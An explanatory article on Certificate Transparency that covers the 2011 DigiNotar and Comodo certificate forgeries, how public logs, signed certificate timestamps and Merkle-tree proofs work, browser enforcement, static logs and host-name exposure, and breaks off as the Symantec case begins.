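# Certificate Transparency: public logs as a check on trusted key holders, and proposals to extend them to AI

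## Certificate authorities and the DigiNotar forgeries of 2011

Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs that record the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. Engineers at Google designed it between 2011 and 2013, after an intruder at the Dutch company DigiNotar forged more than 500 certificates. An attacker used one of them to intercept Google traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. The logs let website owners find certificates issued for their sites, but do not stop a company from signing a false one. The same design now covers some of the software that runs AI models, and researchers have proposed extending it to the training and release of the models themselves.

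### Keys, signatures and certificates

The operator of a secure website has two related numbers, a private key and a public key. The operator keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who asks. Computing the private key from the public one should take too long to be practical for any attacker. The operator can sign documents with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

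In practice the owner signs a hash of the document. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the commonly used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing one comma gives a completely different hash, and nobody should be able to construct two files with the same hash. A valid signature therefore shows that somebody used this private key on exactly this file, but not that they had the right to use it. This is why the certificates forged in 2011 could carry valid DigiNotar signatures.

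A browser needs the public key of the site it is connecting to, but someone who controls the connection can substitute their own key, read everything the visitor sends and pass it on to the real site. Certificates exist to prevent this, which is called a man-in-the-middle attack. A certificate is a small file that contains a domain name, a public key, a serial number, start and expiry dates and the issuer's name, and is signed by the issuer. The issuer is a certificate authority (CA), an organisation whose signature browsers accept as proof that a key belongs to a given website.

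Before signing a certificate, the CA should check that the applicant controls the domain, for example by emailing an administrator's address there. These checks can be weak. In 2008, according to SSLMate's *Timeline of Certificate Authority Failures*, Mike Zusman registered the address sslcertificates@live.com with Microsoft's email service and used it to get a certificate for live.com from the CA Thawte.

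Browsers carry a built-in list of root certificates, which hold the public keys of the CAs they trust. A CA generally uses its root key only rarely, to sign an intermediate certificate that authorises a second key, and signs websites' certificates with that second key. *Public key pinning* (2011), a post on Google engineer Adam Langley's blog ImperialViolet, describes how the browser checks these signatures. It first checks that the website's certificate has a valid signature from the key above it, then checks that key's certificate in the same way, and continues up the chain until it reaches a root on its list. If it reaches one, and the domain name and dates fit, the page loads without a warning.

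The makers of browsers and operating systems, including Mozilla, Microsoft and Apple, decide which CAs go on the list. The part of each company that does this is called its root program. No state appoints root programs. They have power because a CA that the main browsers do not trust has almost nothing to sell to public websites, since visitors to a site using its certificates would see a warning.

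Certificates last until their expiry date (two years for the DigiNotar forgeries), but a CA can revoke one earlier if a thief copies the website's private key or the CA discovers that it signed something it should not have. The CA either adds the serial number to a signed revocation list or runs a server that answers queries about single certificates under the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). Neither method protected users well in 2011. A browser that requires an answer breaks whenever a hotel login page, a proxy or a firewall blocks the query, so browsers carried on without one. This meant that an attacker who controlled the connection could block the query and go undetected, which is why Langley, in ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2011), called OCSP "basically useless for security". Virus Bulletin (2011), a computer security publication, pointed out in March of that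 year that most browsers did not check for revoked certificates by default. In serious cases, browser makers therefore wrote the bad serial numbers into the browser itself and shipped the block list as a software update.

### Any CA can sign for any site

All of this depends on CAs signing only the certificates they should. Nearly all of the many CAs can sign for any domain name, which makes each one a single point of failure for the whole web, according to Educated Guesswork's *A hard look at Certificate Transparency, Part I*. *Certificate Transparency to the rescue* (2017), an article on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, put the number of root certificates in common lists in the hundreds and described the number of intermediates beneath them as even less certain. A bank gains little by choosing its CA carefully, because an attacker can break into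 a different one.

Even if each CA looks quite safe on its own, the chance that at least one fails can be high. Suppose, hypothetically, that a browser trusts 200 CAs and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a serious breach in a given year. The chance of at least one breach that year is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%.

Intermediate certificates add to the problem because an unrestricted one also lets its holder sign certificates for any domain. In 2011 the Turkish CA TurkTrust applied a test setting to its production system and mistakenly gave two customers intermediate certificates instead of ordinary ones. According to SSLMate, one of the two was used to forge a certificate for google.com sixteen months later.

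In the first big case of 2011, an intruder obtained fraudulent certificates from Comodo, one of the larger CAs, without breaching its own systems. Comodo let its resellers check who controlled a domain. On 15 March the intruder got into one such partner's account and, between six and eight in the evening, had Comodo sign nine certificates. Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) lists the names on them: Google's main site and its mail service, Mozilla's site for browser add-ons, the login pages of Microsoft's Live service, Skype and Yahoo (three certificates), and "global trustee". An internal check at Comodo caught the fraud almost at once, and Comodo revoked the certificates and told the browser makers.

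The public learned of it indirectly, through a change to the source code of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. Jacob Appelbaum, who regularly followed that code, saw a change on the evening of 16 March that made the browser reject certificates with certain serial numbers. He inferred that someone had compromised a CA, and described this in the Tor Project's *Detecting Certificate Authority compromises and web browser collusion* (2011). Outsiders could find out which certificates the browser makers had blocked by reading their code, but there was no public record of the certificates Comodo had signed.

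### The intrusion at DigiNotar

DigiNotar began in 1998 as a venture of Dutch notaries. It issued ordinary website certificates, certificates for legally binding electronic signatures, and certificates for Dutch government services such as vehicle and land registration. Most of what is known about its collapse comes from Fox-IT, a Dutch security company that DigiNotar hired on 30 August 2011 and that continued the work for the Dutch interior ministry. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), reconstructed the intrusion from about 400 disk images.

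The intruder broke into DigiNotar's public web servers on 17 June, worked through the office network and reached the segment with the CA servers on 1 July. The intruder first tried to make certificates on 2 July, first succeeded on 10 July, and eventually controlled all eight CA servers. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), an interim report, described outdated software on the web servers, no antivirus protection on the servers that Fox-IT examined, and all CA servers in one Windows domain, so that a single weak password gave access to every one of them. The CA servers were in a physically well-guarded room, but the intruder reached them over the network.

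DigiNotar kept its private keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures without releasing the key. An employee had to insert a smartcard to activate a key. But Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that some of the CA servers had been producing signed revocation lists automatically, which is possible only with an active key. The intruder could therefore get valid DigiNotar signatures without stealing a key, by sending requests to the module from a machine whose requests it accepted.

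On 19 July a routine automated test that had been out of order started working again and found certificates that did not match the records in DigiNotar's back office. Staff revoked 128 that day, 129 on 21 July and 75 on 27 July, according to Prins. They called in an outside security firm and by the end of the month believed they had contained the incident, but they did not tell the browser makers.

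They had missed at least one, a certificate valid for every address ending in google.com, which the intruder had made on 10 July. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale in Iran, probably by feeding false entries to the servers that translate domain names into network addresses. People who typed a Google address reached an impostor site, and their browsers showed nothing wrong.

The number of people affected can be estimated only because some browsers asked DigiNotar's OCSP server about the certificate. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 distinct internet addresses among the queries, and about 95% of the queries came from Iran. Most of the remaining queries they sampled came from proxies and anonymity services, which people in Iran may well have been using. The researchers treat the address count as a very rough guide to the number of users, since several people can share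 an address, one person can use several, and old browsers such as Internet Explorer 6 never sent the query. Virus Bulletin's *Iranians spied on using rogue DigiNotar certificates* (2011) reports that the security company Trend Micro also noticed, in its own traffic data, an unexpectedly large number of Iranian requests to DigiNotar's checking service.

DigiNotar's server answered "good" to all 654,313 of those queries. This followed the standard of the time, under which "good" meant only that the CA had not revoked that serial number. The server did not check whether DigiNotar had any record of issuing it. On 1 September, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed the server to answer "revoked" for every serial number missing from the back-office records, which allowed it to reject forgeries that the company had not yet identified.

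### How the forgery came to light

On 28 August an Iranian user who called himself Alibo posted on Google's help forum that Chrome had warned him about Gmail's certificate. Dark Reading's *Gmail Attack Highlights Web Insecurity* reports that he suspected his government or his internet provider, and that the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike confirmed that the certificate's signature was valid. Under the ordinary rules, a valid signature meant that Chrome should have accepted the certificate.

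Chrome applied an extra rule, called key pinning, to most Google sites. Langley had announced it in May in a post on ImperialViolet. Starting with version 13, the certificate chain for these sites had to contain one of a few public keys written into the browser, those of Verisign, Google's own CA, Equifax and GeoTrust. DigiNotar's key was not among them.

Discovering the forgery took a good deal of luck. The attacker had chosen a Google domain, although the intruder had also forged certificates for Facebook, Twitter, Skype, Yahoo and the CIA. Some of the victims used a recent version of Chrome, although commenters on Google's *An update on attempted man-in-the-middle attacks* (2011) complained that US export rules kept Iranians from downloading the browser. One of the victims also posted the warning. In *Diginotar broken arrow as a tour-de-force of PKI fail*, a mailing-list discussion a week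 later, Langley (2011) wrote that he believed no other browser had pinning.

Langley opposed extending pinning to everyone, even though it had just proved useful. In the same message he called built-in pins "a crappy, dangerous solution" that was tolerable in Chrome only because Google could update nearly every copy within a short time. When a site changes its CA, any browser with an old list locks its visitors out. A browser maker also cannot maintain a list of keys by hand for the whole web. In *Public Key Pinning Extension for HTTP*, a proposal to let sites set their own pins, Evans (2013) conceded that Chrome's list was effective but did not scale.

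### The end of DigiNotar

DigiNotar revoked the Google certificate on the evening of 29 August, but by then the browser makers were concerned with more than single certificates. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011), published on 2 September, announced the complete and permanent removal of DigiNotar from its root program and gave three reasons. DigiNotar had known about forgeries for six weeks without notifying Mozilla, even though some were for Mozilla's own add-ons site. Nobody could tell how many forgeries there were, and people were already using them in attacks. Mozilla contrasted this with Comodo, which had detected and contained its problem, reported it immediately, and stayed in the program.

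At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for public services. The government's computer emergency team had judged that those systems were separate and unharmed. After an audit, the team withdrew that judgment and Mozilla withdrew the exemption. Mozilla also had to block DigiNotar's intermediate certificates by name, as Infosecurity Magazine's *mozilla has distrust for diginotar certificates* explains. Removing the root alone would have left browsers able to build a valid chain through any other CA that had signed one of those intermediates.

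A commenter on Mozilla's post objected that a single organisation was acting as judge, jury and executioner, and harming many customers who had done nothing wrong. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla answered that no CA has a right to be included in Mozilla's products and that people who disliked the decision could use another browser. He acknowledged that the decision hurt innocent customers, but he saw no narrower remedy because an unknown number of forged certificates were in circulation.

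The Dutch state put its own director in charge of DigiNotar's operations on 3 September. On 14 September the telecommunications regulator ended the company's registration as an issuer of legally binding signatures, and on 20 September a court in Haarlem declared DigiNotar bankrupt.

Hoogstraaten and colleagues at Fox-IT never established how many certificates the intruder had made. They identified 531 from the servers' log files, under 53 names, but could recover only 333 of them. The logs gave names for the other 198 but not the serial numbers DigiNotar would have needed to revoke them. Databases on four of the servers also held 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The serial number of the certificate used in Iran appeared only in a deleted database file that Fox-IT restored.

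The 531 are only the certificates that investigators flagged for their conspicuous names. A forgery for an unremarkable Dutch company would have looked legitimate. The logs were on machines that the intruder controlled and showed signs of tampering, so they could not rule out more forgeries. The intruder could have saved a copy of the database, signed new certificates and then restored the old copy. He might also have made near-duplicates of real certificates, with the same serial number and dates but a different key. The report concluded that the total was "unverifiable" and that nobody could still rely on any certificate from the affected CAs, including those dated before the break-in.

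So the only record of what DigiNotar had signed was its own, which could not be trusted after the intrusion, and outsiders had no substitute. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, ran a survey of certificates in use on public servers, and Mozilla used its data to find and warn DigiNotar's customers. But such a survey would miss forged certificates, because it collects what real websites present, and an attacker shows a forged certificate only to the people under attack.

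### From trusted signers to a public record

On 22 November 2011, two months after the bankruptcy, Langley and his Google colleague Ben Laurie proposed a different arrangement in *Certificate Authority Transparency and Auditability* (Laurie and Langley, 2011). Their first goal was to make it "impossible (or at least very difficult)" for a CA to issue a certificate for a domain without the owner's knowledge. Their second was to protect users from forged certificates. They credited conversations with the EFF about its Sovereign Keys scheme as part of their inspiration.

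Laurie and Langley proposed publishing CAs' certificates in logs that anyone can read. Publication alone would deal with honest mistakes, but a dishonest CA, or an intruder at an honest one, would leave a forged certificate out of the logs. Browsers would therefore reject any certificate that arrived without proof that it was in a log. Laurie and Langley also considered a log that conspires with the CA and issues false proofs. They admitted that the scheme would fail to protect users from this in the short term, but the false proof would later serve as evidence against the log.

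A year later, Langley criticized the old system at a meeting of internet engineers, saying that certificates are "public statements that everyone trusts, but they aren't public record". In his notes for the talk, ImperialViolet's *Certificate Transparency* (2012), he wrote that he knew about Google's real certificates but had no way of knowing whether there were others. CAs faced no accountability unless somebody caught them in public.

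Much of the design follows from what had failed in 2011. The website delivers the proof along with its certificate so that the browser does not have to contact a third party before loading a page, the requirement that had made OCSP useless. Participation must not depend on website owners volunteering, because few had done so for other optional protections. The scheme also leaves website owners to judge which certificates are genuine. In his announcement on ImperialViolet, Langley argued that only they can say with authority which certificates they asked for, because large sites use many at once and change them often.

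Emilia Kasper, also at Google, joined Laurie and Langley in writing the draft standard, *Certificate Transparency* (2012). Google opened its first log in March 2013 and filled it with certificates found by its web crawler. In June the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued the design as RFC 6962, labelled "experimental". These dates come from *Our Story*, the Certificate Transparency project's own history.

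Under Certificate Transparency, the intruder behind the Iranian attack would have had to log the Google certificate he forged on 10 July. Otherwise, browsers would have rejected it and the attack would have failed. Once logged, the certificate would soon have been public, giving Google more than three weeks to respond before the mass interception began on 4 August. That warning would have helped only if someone at Google was reading the log and browser makers then pushed out a block, because revocation alone would have been as weak as before. A more impatient attacker would have used the certificate within the hour, leaving Google almost no time to respond.

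Educated Guesswork gives a reason to doubt that any scheme of this kind could prevent such forgeries. Outsiders cannot verify for themselves who owns a domain name. Tying each name permanently to a key would remove the need for the CA's judgment, but an owner who lost the key would then lose the name for good. Anyone with the discretion to help that owner could also use it to help a thief. A log leaves this discretion with the CA but exposes how the CA has used it. Logging works best for sites like Google's, whose staff know which certificates they ordered, while a false certificate for a small site can easily go unnoticed. But once anyone finds one bad certificate from a CA, investigators can check everything else that CA has logged, which Fox-IT could not do at DigiNotar.

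## How a certificate log works

Certificate Transparency adds some steps to issuing a certificate and one check to loading a page. CAs and browsers do this work, so website owners rarely notice it. The example below uses an imaginary shop at shop.example to show the procedure that Laurie, Langley and Kasper set out in RFC 6962.

### From application to public record

The shop's owner applies to a CA, which checks as before that the applicant controls the domain. Before issuing the certificate, the CA now has to collect evidence of logging and put it inside the certificate. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a design guide for such systems, points out that this is circular. A log can provide evidence only for a certificate it has received, but adding that evidence changes the certificate.

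CAs get around this with a precertificate, which has the same contents as the future certificate plus a "poison" field marked as critical. Software must reject any certificate with a critical field it does not understand, so nobody can run a website with a precertificate. The CA signs the precertificate, and RFC 6962 treats that signature as a binding statement of intent to issue the final certificate. Signing one without the domain owner's permission therefore counts as misissuance, even if the CA never issues the final certificate.

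The CA sends the precertificate to several logs, with the intermediate certificates that link it to a root. Each log checks that the chain of signatures ends at a root on its own list, which keeps out spam and ties every entry to a responsible CA. The log must store the whole chain, because otherwise a CA could avoid blame by submitting only part of it. Google's guide describes a log's role as observing rather than policing. The log does not check whether the shop's owner wanted the certificate, and it may even accept certificates that have expired or contain technical faults, since these are also evidence of what the CA has signed.

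If the chain is valid, the log immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). An SCT contains the log's identifier, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over that time and the certificate's contents. It is a promise to add the certificate to the public log within a fixed period, called the maximum merge delay. The usual limit is 24 hours, according to *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs* (Aas, 2025), a post from Let's Encrypt, the non-profit CA that issues most of the web's certificates. Because the SCT is only a promise, the CA does not have to wait for the log to update its database.

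The CA then removes the poison field, inserts the SCTs and signs the finished certificate. When a customer visits the shop, the browser removes the SCTs to recover the contents that the logs signed. It checks each log's signature with a public key from a built-in list of logs, without contacting the logs. RFC 6962 also lets the web server send SCTs separately, but most servers do not support this.

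The log adds its new entries and signs a new tree head, which contains the number of entries, the time and a single hash computed from all the entries. A monitor downloads the tree head and the entries, recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the one in the tree head. When the next tree head appears, the monitor does the same with the new entries. If the owner of shop.example has asked a monitoring service to watch the domain, the service reports the new certificate, and the owner can tell whether they ordered it.

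Each party checks some things for itself and takes others on trust:

| Party | Checks | Takes on trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Browser | The signatures of the CA and the logs | That the CA checked who controls the domain, and that the logs will publish the certificate |
| CA | The logs' signatures, if it is careful | That browsers will go on accepting the logs it chose |
| Log | That the chain ends at an accepted root | That the CA had the owner's permission |
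| Monitor | The log's signature and hashes | That the log shows everyone else the same entries |
| Website owner | Whether they ordered the certificate | That the monitor reports every certificate for the domain |

A valid SCT shows that a log received the certificate and committed to publishing it. It doesn't guarantee that the certificate is genuine, because the domain's owner may never check the logs, or the CA may refuse to revoke a certificate the owner disputes. Even if everyone does their job, a forger can use a certificate for up to the full merge delay before the public can see it.

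Browsers accept a log's promise to include a certificate instead of requesting proof that the certificate is there. Waiting for that proof would delay the page, and the request would reveal to the log's operator which site the person was visiting. Keeler (2025), in *Certificate Transparency is now enforced in Firefox on desktop platforms*, wrote that Firefox can skip "the complicated Merkle tree stuff" and treat SCTs as extra signatures. Someone else then has to check that log operators keep their promises. Several have broken them by accident, and a dishonest operator could do so on purpose.

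### The Merkle tree

The complicated part of a log's design is for the monitors. The operator could delete or alter an embarrassing entry and hope that nobody had kept a copy. Publishing a hash of the whole list would expose the change, but anyone checking the hash would need the whole list. According to an essay in Educated Guesswork, Let's Encrypt alone had about 300 million valid certificates when the essay appeared and was issuing over 3 million more a day. At a kilobyte each, those 300 million certificates would take up 300 gigabytes.

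Logs use a Merkle tree instead, a structure that Ralph Merkle introduced in his doctoral thesis in 1979. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash is left, called the root hash (which has nothing to do with a CA's root key). RFC 6962 defines two operations, where H is SHA-256, the sign || means that two strings are joined end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes:

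- leaf = H(0x00 || entry)
- node = H(0x01 || left || right)

The different first bytes distinguish entries from nodes. Without them, somebody could join the two hashes below a node into a 64-byte string and present it as a log entry. Its hash would equal the node's hash, so a false proof built on it would pass verification.

Take a log with eight entries, and write L1 to L8 for their leaf hashes. Let A be the hash that covers entries 1 to 4, B the hash of entries 5 and 6, and C the hash of entries 7 and 8. Then B = H(0x01 || L5 || L6), and C combines L7 and L8 in the same way. The root hash of the whole log is

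H(0x01 || A || H(0x01 || B || C)).

#### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the shop's certificate is entry 6, and an auditor who has the certificate and the log's signed tree head wants to know whether the log kept its promise. The log sends three hashes: L5, C and A. The auditor then computes:

1. L6 = H(0x00 || entry 6), from the certificate and its timestamp
2. B = H(0x01 || L5 || L6)
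3. the hash of entries 5 to 8 = H(0x01 || B || C)
4. the root hash = H(0x01 || A || the result of step 3)

If the result matches the root hash in the tree head, entry 6 is in the log. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof. The auditor never sees the other seven entries and does not have to trust the three hashes, since a wrong hash would give the wrong root. To fake a proof, the operator would need two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

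Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. A proof for a log with a billion entries (about 2^30) therefore needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte at 32 bytes each.

#### Proving that nothing old has changed

An inclusion proof concerns one tree at one moment. A monitor also needs to know that today's log still contains everything from yesterday's, in the same order. Suppose it saved the tree head when the log had only six entries. If the number of entries is not a power of two, RFC 6962 puts the largest smaller power of two on the left and the remainder on the right. Six entries therefore split into four and two, and the old root hash was

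H(0x01 || A || B).

The log now has eight entries and a new root. To show that it has only added entries, the log sends A, B and C. The monitor first combines A and B and checks that it gets the old root it saved. It then combines B with C, and A with the result, and checks that it gets the new root. If both match, the same A and B are in both trees. A and B depend on every byte of the first six entries, so those six entries cannot have changed.

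If the operator had secretly altered entry 3, the new tree would have a different hash in place of A. The original A would give only the old root and the altered hash only the new one, so no single set of hashes would pass both checks. The same would happen if the operator deleted an entry or changed the order.

This is a consistency proof. By the formula in RFC 6962, it takes at most 31 hashes for a log of a billion entries. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019), an essay by the programmer Russ Cox, contrasts this with Git, which software developers use to track versions. Git makes a similar check on a remote copy of a project, but has to download all the new records to do it.

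Both proofs depend on the tree head that the observer has. An operator who signs two trees, one for the victims of an attack and one for everybody else, can supply valid proofs for each, and observers could discover the fraud only by comparing their tree heads. Cox points out that the operator would have to keep up the deception indefinitely, because a victim's software accepts a later tree only if it extends the false one.

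### What makes CAs log

CAs would have little reason to log certificates if browsers accepted unlogged ones. RFC 6962 requires browsers to reject them, but doing so in 2013 would have blocked nearly the whole web. Google therefore tightened Chrome's rules in stages, as Chromium's documentation describes.

From 1 January 2015 Chrome required logging for Extended Validation certificates, for which the CA also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. If a certificate did not meet the requirement, the site lost its special status in the browser, but visitors saw no warning. From 1 June 2016 Chrome required logging for all new certificates from one company, Symantec, and rejected those that did not comply. The requirement now covers every publicly trusted certificate issued after 30 April 2018. If one comes without proof of logging, Chrome blocks the connection and shows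 a full-page warning.

Apple followed with certificates issued after 15 October 2018, according to the Certificate Transparency project's history. Mozilla did not begin enforcement until the desktop version of Firefox 135, on 4 February 2025, so for almost seven years after Chrome's general rule a forger could still have used an unlogged certificate against Firefox users. In the discussion of Keeler's announcement, a participant asked how Mozilla had dealt with the objections in Educated Guesswork, whose author had worked at Mozilla. Keeler did not fundamentally disagree that the design is complicated for the fairly weak security it provides, but still considered it useful.

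#### How many logs, and whose

Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires SCTs from two different logs for certificates that last up to 180 days and from three for longer ones. At least two of the logs must have different operators. Apple has required the same numbers since April 2021, a change announced in *Apple's Next CT Policy Update* (Wilson, 2021). It also limits how many SCTs from one operator count toward the total. Firefox essentially requires two SCTs.

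Under the rule about operators, a forger who wants to keep a certificate secret needs false promises from at least two organisations. Having several SCTs also protects honest websites if Google removes a log from its list of accepted logs. A certificate can keep working as long as one of its embedded SCTs comes from a log that is still accepted, and SCTs that the removed log issued before its retirement still count towards the total.

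Until 2022, Google also required one SCT from a log that it ran. O'Brien (2022), in *Chrome CT Policy Update*, announced that the requirement for two distinct log operators would replace this rule for certificates issued from 15 April of that year. Google still has a lot of influence because Firefox and Microsoft's Edge take their lists of acceptable logs from Chrome, and only Apple keeps a separate list.

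A company can run a log without the formal audit that a certificate authority needs, because outsiders can measure whether the log is available and correct. Apple requires 99% uptime and forbids logs from showing different trees to different people. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes how an automated monitor at Google checks availability, inclusion and consistency, and how security engineers take turns dealing with the failures it finds.

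Chrome's enforcement has a small gap, because the browser stops checking for SCTs if it has not received a new list of logs for 70 days. Without a new list it does not recognise the newest logs, so it would start rejecting good certificates if it kept checking. Stopping the checks keeps websites working in out-of-date browsers, but it leaves users of those browsers with no protection from unlogged certificates.

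Even CAs that try to comply get the details wrong. Ayer (2025), in *Certificate Authorities Are Once Again Issuing Certificates That Don't Work*, found 16 CAs whose certificates some or all of the main browsers rejected. Andrew Ayer, who runs the monitoring company SSLMate, noticed the problem when CAs started using new logs for certificates that expire in the first half of 2027. Apple's list lacked DigiCert's new logs, and Google's own new logs had been added to Chrome's list 40 days late because somebody had set a 70-day timer instead of a 30-day one. Both companies accepted plenty of other logs, but the CAs had not checked both lists. Cybertrust Japan instead left out part of each SCT when copying it into the certificate, which made the log's signature invalid.

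Until 2026, CAs were allowed to issue unlogged certificates. These did not work in browsers, but some customers wanted them for other uses. Google's root program now requires CAs to log every precertificate and every final certificate in at least one log. On 1 June 2026, DigiCert, one of the largest commercial CAs, stopped letting customers opt out of logging. *Chrome Policy Update 2026*, from the certificate reseller Certera, gives Google's deadline as 15 June. A CA still breaks no rule if it logs a certificate once but collects too few SCTs, though the customer's certificate will not work in browsers.

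The rule about final certificates makes the record more complete, since a precertificate shows only what a CA intended to sign. But it constrains only CAs that follow the rules. A forger with a stolen key can still skip the logs and attack software that does not check SCTs. This weakness mattered in 2026, when it turned out that anyone could work out signing keys at the CA eMudhra.

### Billions of entries and a cheaper kind of log

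The public logs now hold 127.4 billion entries for 30.1 billion certificates, according to ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, which indexes all the logs. Certificates average about four entries because CAs submit each one to several logs, and the precertificate and final certificate count separately. The index covers 84 active logs and 115 closed to new entries.

To keep logs from growing indefinitely, operators divide each one into shards by the certificates' expiry dates, with each shard usually covering six months. Once every certificate in a shard has expired, the operator can shut the shard down. After that, anyone investigating an old certificate depends on copies that others have kept. In December 2025, Ayer's company had a copy of every log in a 51-terabyte database.

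RFC 6962 was not designed for this many certificates. Aas writes that Let's Encrypt now issues more certificates in one day than existed in 2013. Its logs cost nearly a million dollars a year to run, mostly because they kept their entries in relational databases, which need large machines with fast disks. A single shard took up 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when it reached the database software's 16-terabyte limit. Monitors that tried to download a whole log sometimes overloaded it. When operators slowed the downloads to prevent this, bad certificates took longer to discover.

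A log that has issued an SCT must add the entry within the merge delay, even if its database breaks down an hour later. Several important logs have missed this deadline, and browser makers can remove a log from their lists for doing so.

The Internet Engineering Task Force had already published RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, in December 2021. It formally replaces RFC 6962, but the logs never moved to it. Ayer calls it "dead-on-arrival" and partly blames its incompatibility with everything already in use.

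A more modest change succeeded. In March 2024 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda presented Sunlight, log software he had developed with Let's Encrypt (Valsorda, 2024, *The Sunlight CT log implementation and monitoring API*). CAs submit certificates to it as before, but Sunlight changes how monitors read the log and when the log signs.

#### Files instead of a database

An RFC 6962 log computes each proof on request. A log in the new format, the Static CT API, publishes ordinary files called tiles, each with up to 256 entries or hashes, and readers assemble the proofs themselves. This works because a completed part of a Merkle tree never changes. In the example above, A stays the same however many entries are added to the log. Any web cache can therefore keep a full tile and serve it to everyone.

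Readers download more data than they need. Cox calculated that a proof from a log of 100 million entries takes about 24 kilobytes in tiles of this size, though its hashes alone would fit in one kilobyte. But readers can reuse the tiles, and the operator no longer needs a database or a server that computes answers.

The new logs also add each entry to the tree before signing its SCT. Sunlight collects submissions for about a second, adds them to the tree and returns the SCTs, on average about 0.7 seconds after submission. Honest operators can no longer miss the merge deadline by accident, and Google and Apple allow these logs a merge delay of at most one minute. A dishonest operator could still sign an SCT and leave the certificate out, and the browser would not notice. But the SCT now includes the entry's position in the log, so an auditor knows where to look.

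Let's Encrypt tested three Sunlight logs for a year with all of its own certificates. *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025) reports that one server could handle the submissions to each log. Valsorda estimated the total cost of his own similar log at about $10,000 a year. McPherrin expected production logs at Let's Encrypt to cost more than that, but far less than the old ones.

Laurie liked the design but worried about outages. A log with only one server will sometimes be unable to accept certificates, and he thought browsers should perhaps require more SCTs to compensate. He also feared that many logs would fail together if they used the same storage provider. Valsorda replied that a CA can turn to another log during an outage. Certificates that already have their SCTs keep working, and a log can be down for 22 hours in three months and still meet the 99% requirement. McPherrin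 conceded the point about shared storage, but noted that the logs of Let's Encrypt, DigiCert and TrustAsia all appeared to run on Amazon's cloud already. The trial year went well, which supports Valsorda on ordinary outages, but it provides little evidence on whether logs with shared storage would fail together, since one organisation ran all three trial logs.

Google began accepting applications from static logs on 1 April 2025 (Google's *Certificate Transparency Log Policy*), but for a time every certificate still needed one SCT from a log of the old type. In *Discussion*, a thread on Google's policy list, the Chrome team said this requirement could be removed in mid-March 2026 at the earliest. Chrome's current policy no longer lists the requirement. By December 2025, almost half of the logs for the first half of 2027 were static. Let's Encrypt closed its old logs to new entries around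 the end of November 2025, kept them readable until the end of February 2026, and now runs only static logs (Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Transparency (CT) Logs*).

Monitors had to update their software because the new way of reading a log is incompatible with the old one. McPherrin warned that a monitor without the update would retrieve only part of the record. A website owner who relies on such a monitor could miss a forged certificate even though it is in a public log.

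Google and the internet company Cloudflare are testing a design, called Merkle Tree Certificates, that would eliminate the promise. The CA keeps its own log of what it issues, other parties countersign the log, and each certificate contains an inclusion proof that the browser checks. For now, an ordinary certificate backs up every such connection. Google (2026) plans to invite established log operators to help start public use in the first quarter of 2027.

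### Host names in public view

Everything in a logged certificate is public, including the full names of the servers it covers. If a company got a certificate for merger-with-acme.example.com before announcing the merger, anyone who reads the logs could learn of the plan within a day, or within a minute if the log is static. Names such as vpn-test or old-payroll also show attackers which servers might be worth attacking. DigiCert says its customers gave branding, privacy and network security as their reasons for keeping certificates out of the logs.

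Chrome's engineers considered several proposals for hiding parts of names and rejected them all. They argue in their documentation that a CA or an attacker could use any such feature to hide a forged certificate from the domain's owner. They also point out that researchers were already collecting most certificates by scanning the internet. That is true of public websites, but a scan cannot find a server that only a company's own staff can reach. If that server has a public certificate, the logs reveal its name too.

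Companies can keep internal server names private in two ways. A wildcard certificate for *.internal.example.com covers every server directly under that name without listing them, but anyone who steals its key can impersonate all of them. A company can also run a private CA that only its own computers trust, since the logging rules do not apply to private CAs. DigiCert now directs customers who used to opt out of logging to private certificates.

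More people may well read the logs to find host names than to catch forgeries. ctlogs.dev offers a searchable history of 6.8 billion host names and advertises it for penetration tests, brand protection and reviews of suppliers. In August 2025 Valsorda examined two new programs for reading logs and found that neither checked the log's signature or whether the entries belonged to the signed tree. He guessed that programs like these, which use only the names, account for a large share of all log traffic, perhaps most of it (Valsorda (2025), in *The names tiles Static CT API extension*).

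To save bandwidth, Valsorda proposed that logs also offer files with little more than the names, less than a twentieth of the size of the full ones. Another participant, Seo Suchan, objected that website owners might use these files to watch their own domains. The signed tree does not cover the files, so a dishonest log operator could leave a forged certificate out of them without breaking any proof. Valsorda answered that the programs he had in mind were already not checking any proofs. He added the files to Sunlight that month, with a warning at the top of the documentation.

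## Symantec, 2015 to 2018: evidence from the logs leads to removal

On 14 September 2015 Thawte, a CA, signed a precertificate for google.com that Google had not ordered. Thawte was a brand of Symantec, an American security company that had bought VeriSign's certificate business in 2010 and become one of the largest CAs. Four days later, Somogyi and Eijdenberg (2015) announced in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* that Google had found the precertificate in its own logs and DigiCert's. The precertificate was for an Extended Validation certificate, the only kind that Chrome then required to be logged.

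Symantec told Google that the precertificate came from an internal test. It was valid for one day, Chrome blocked its key, and Google had no reason to think users had been at risk. The EFF saw no sign of malice and described the case as the first reported detection of a misissued certificate through the logs.

### Symantec's count grows from 23 to more than 2,600

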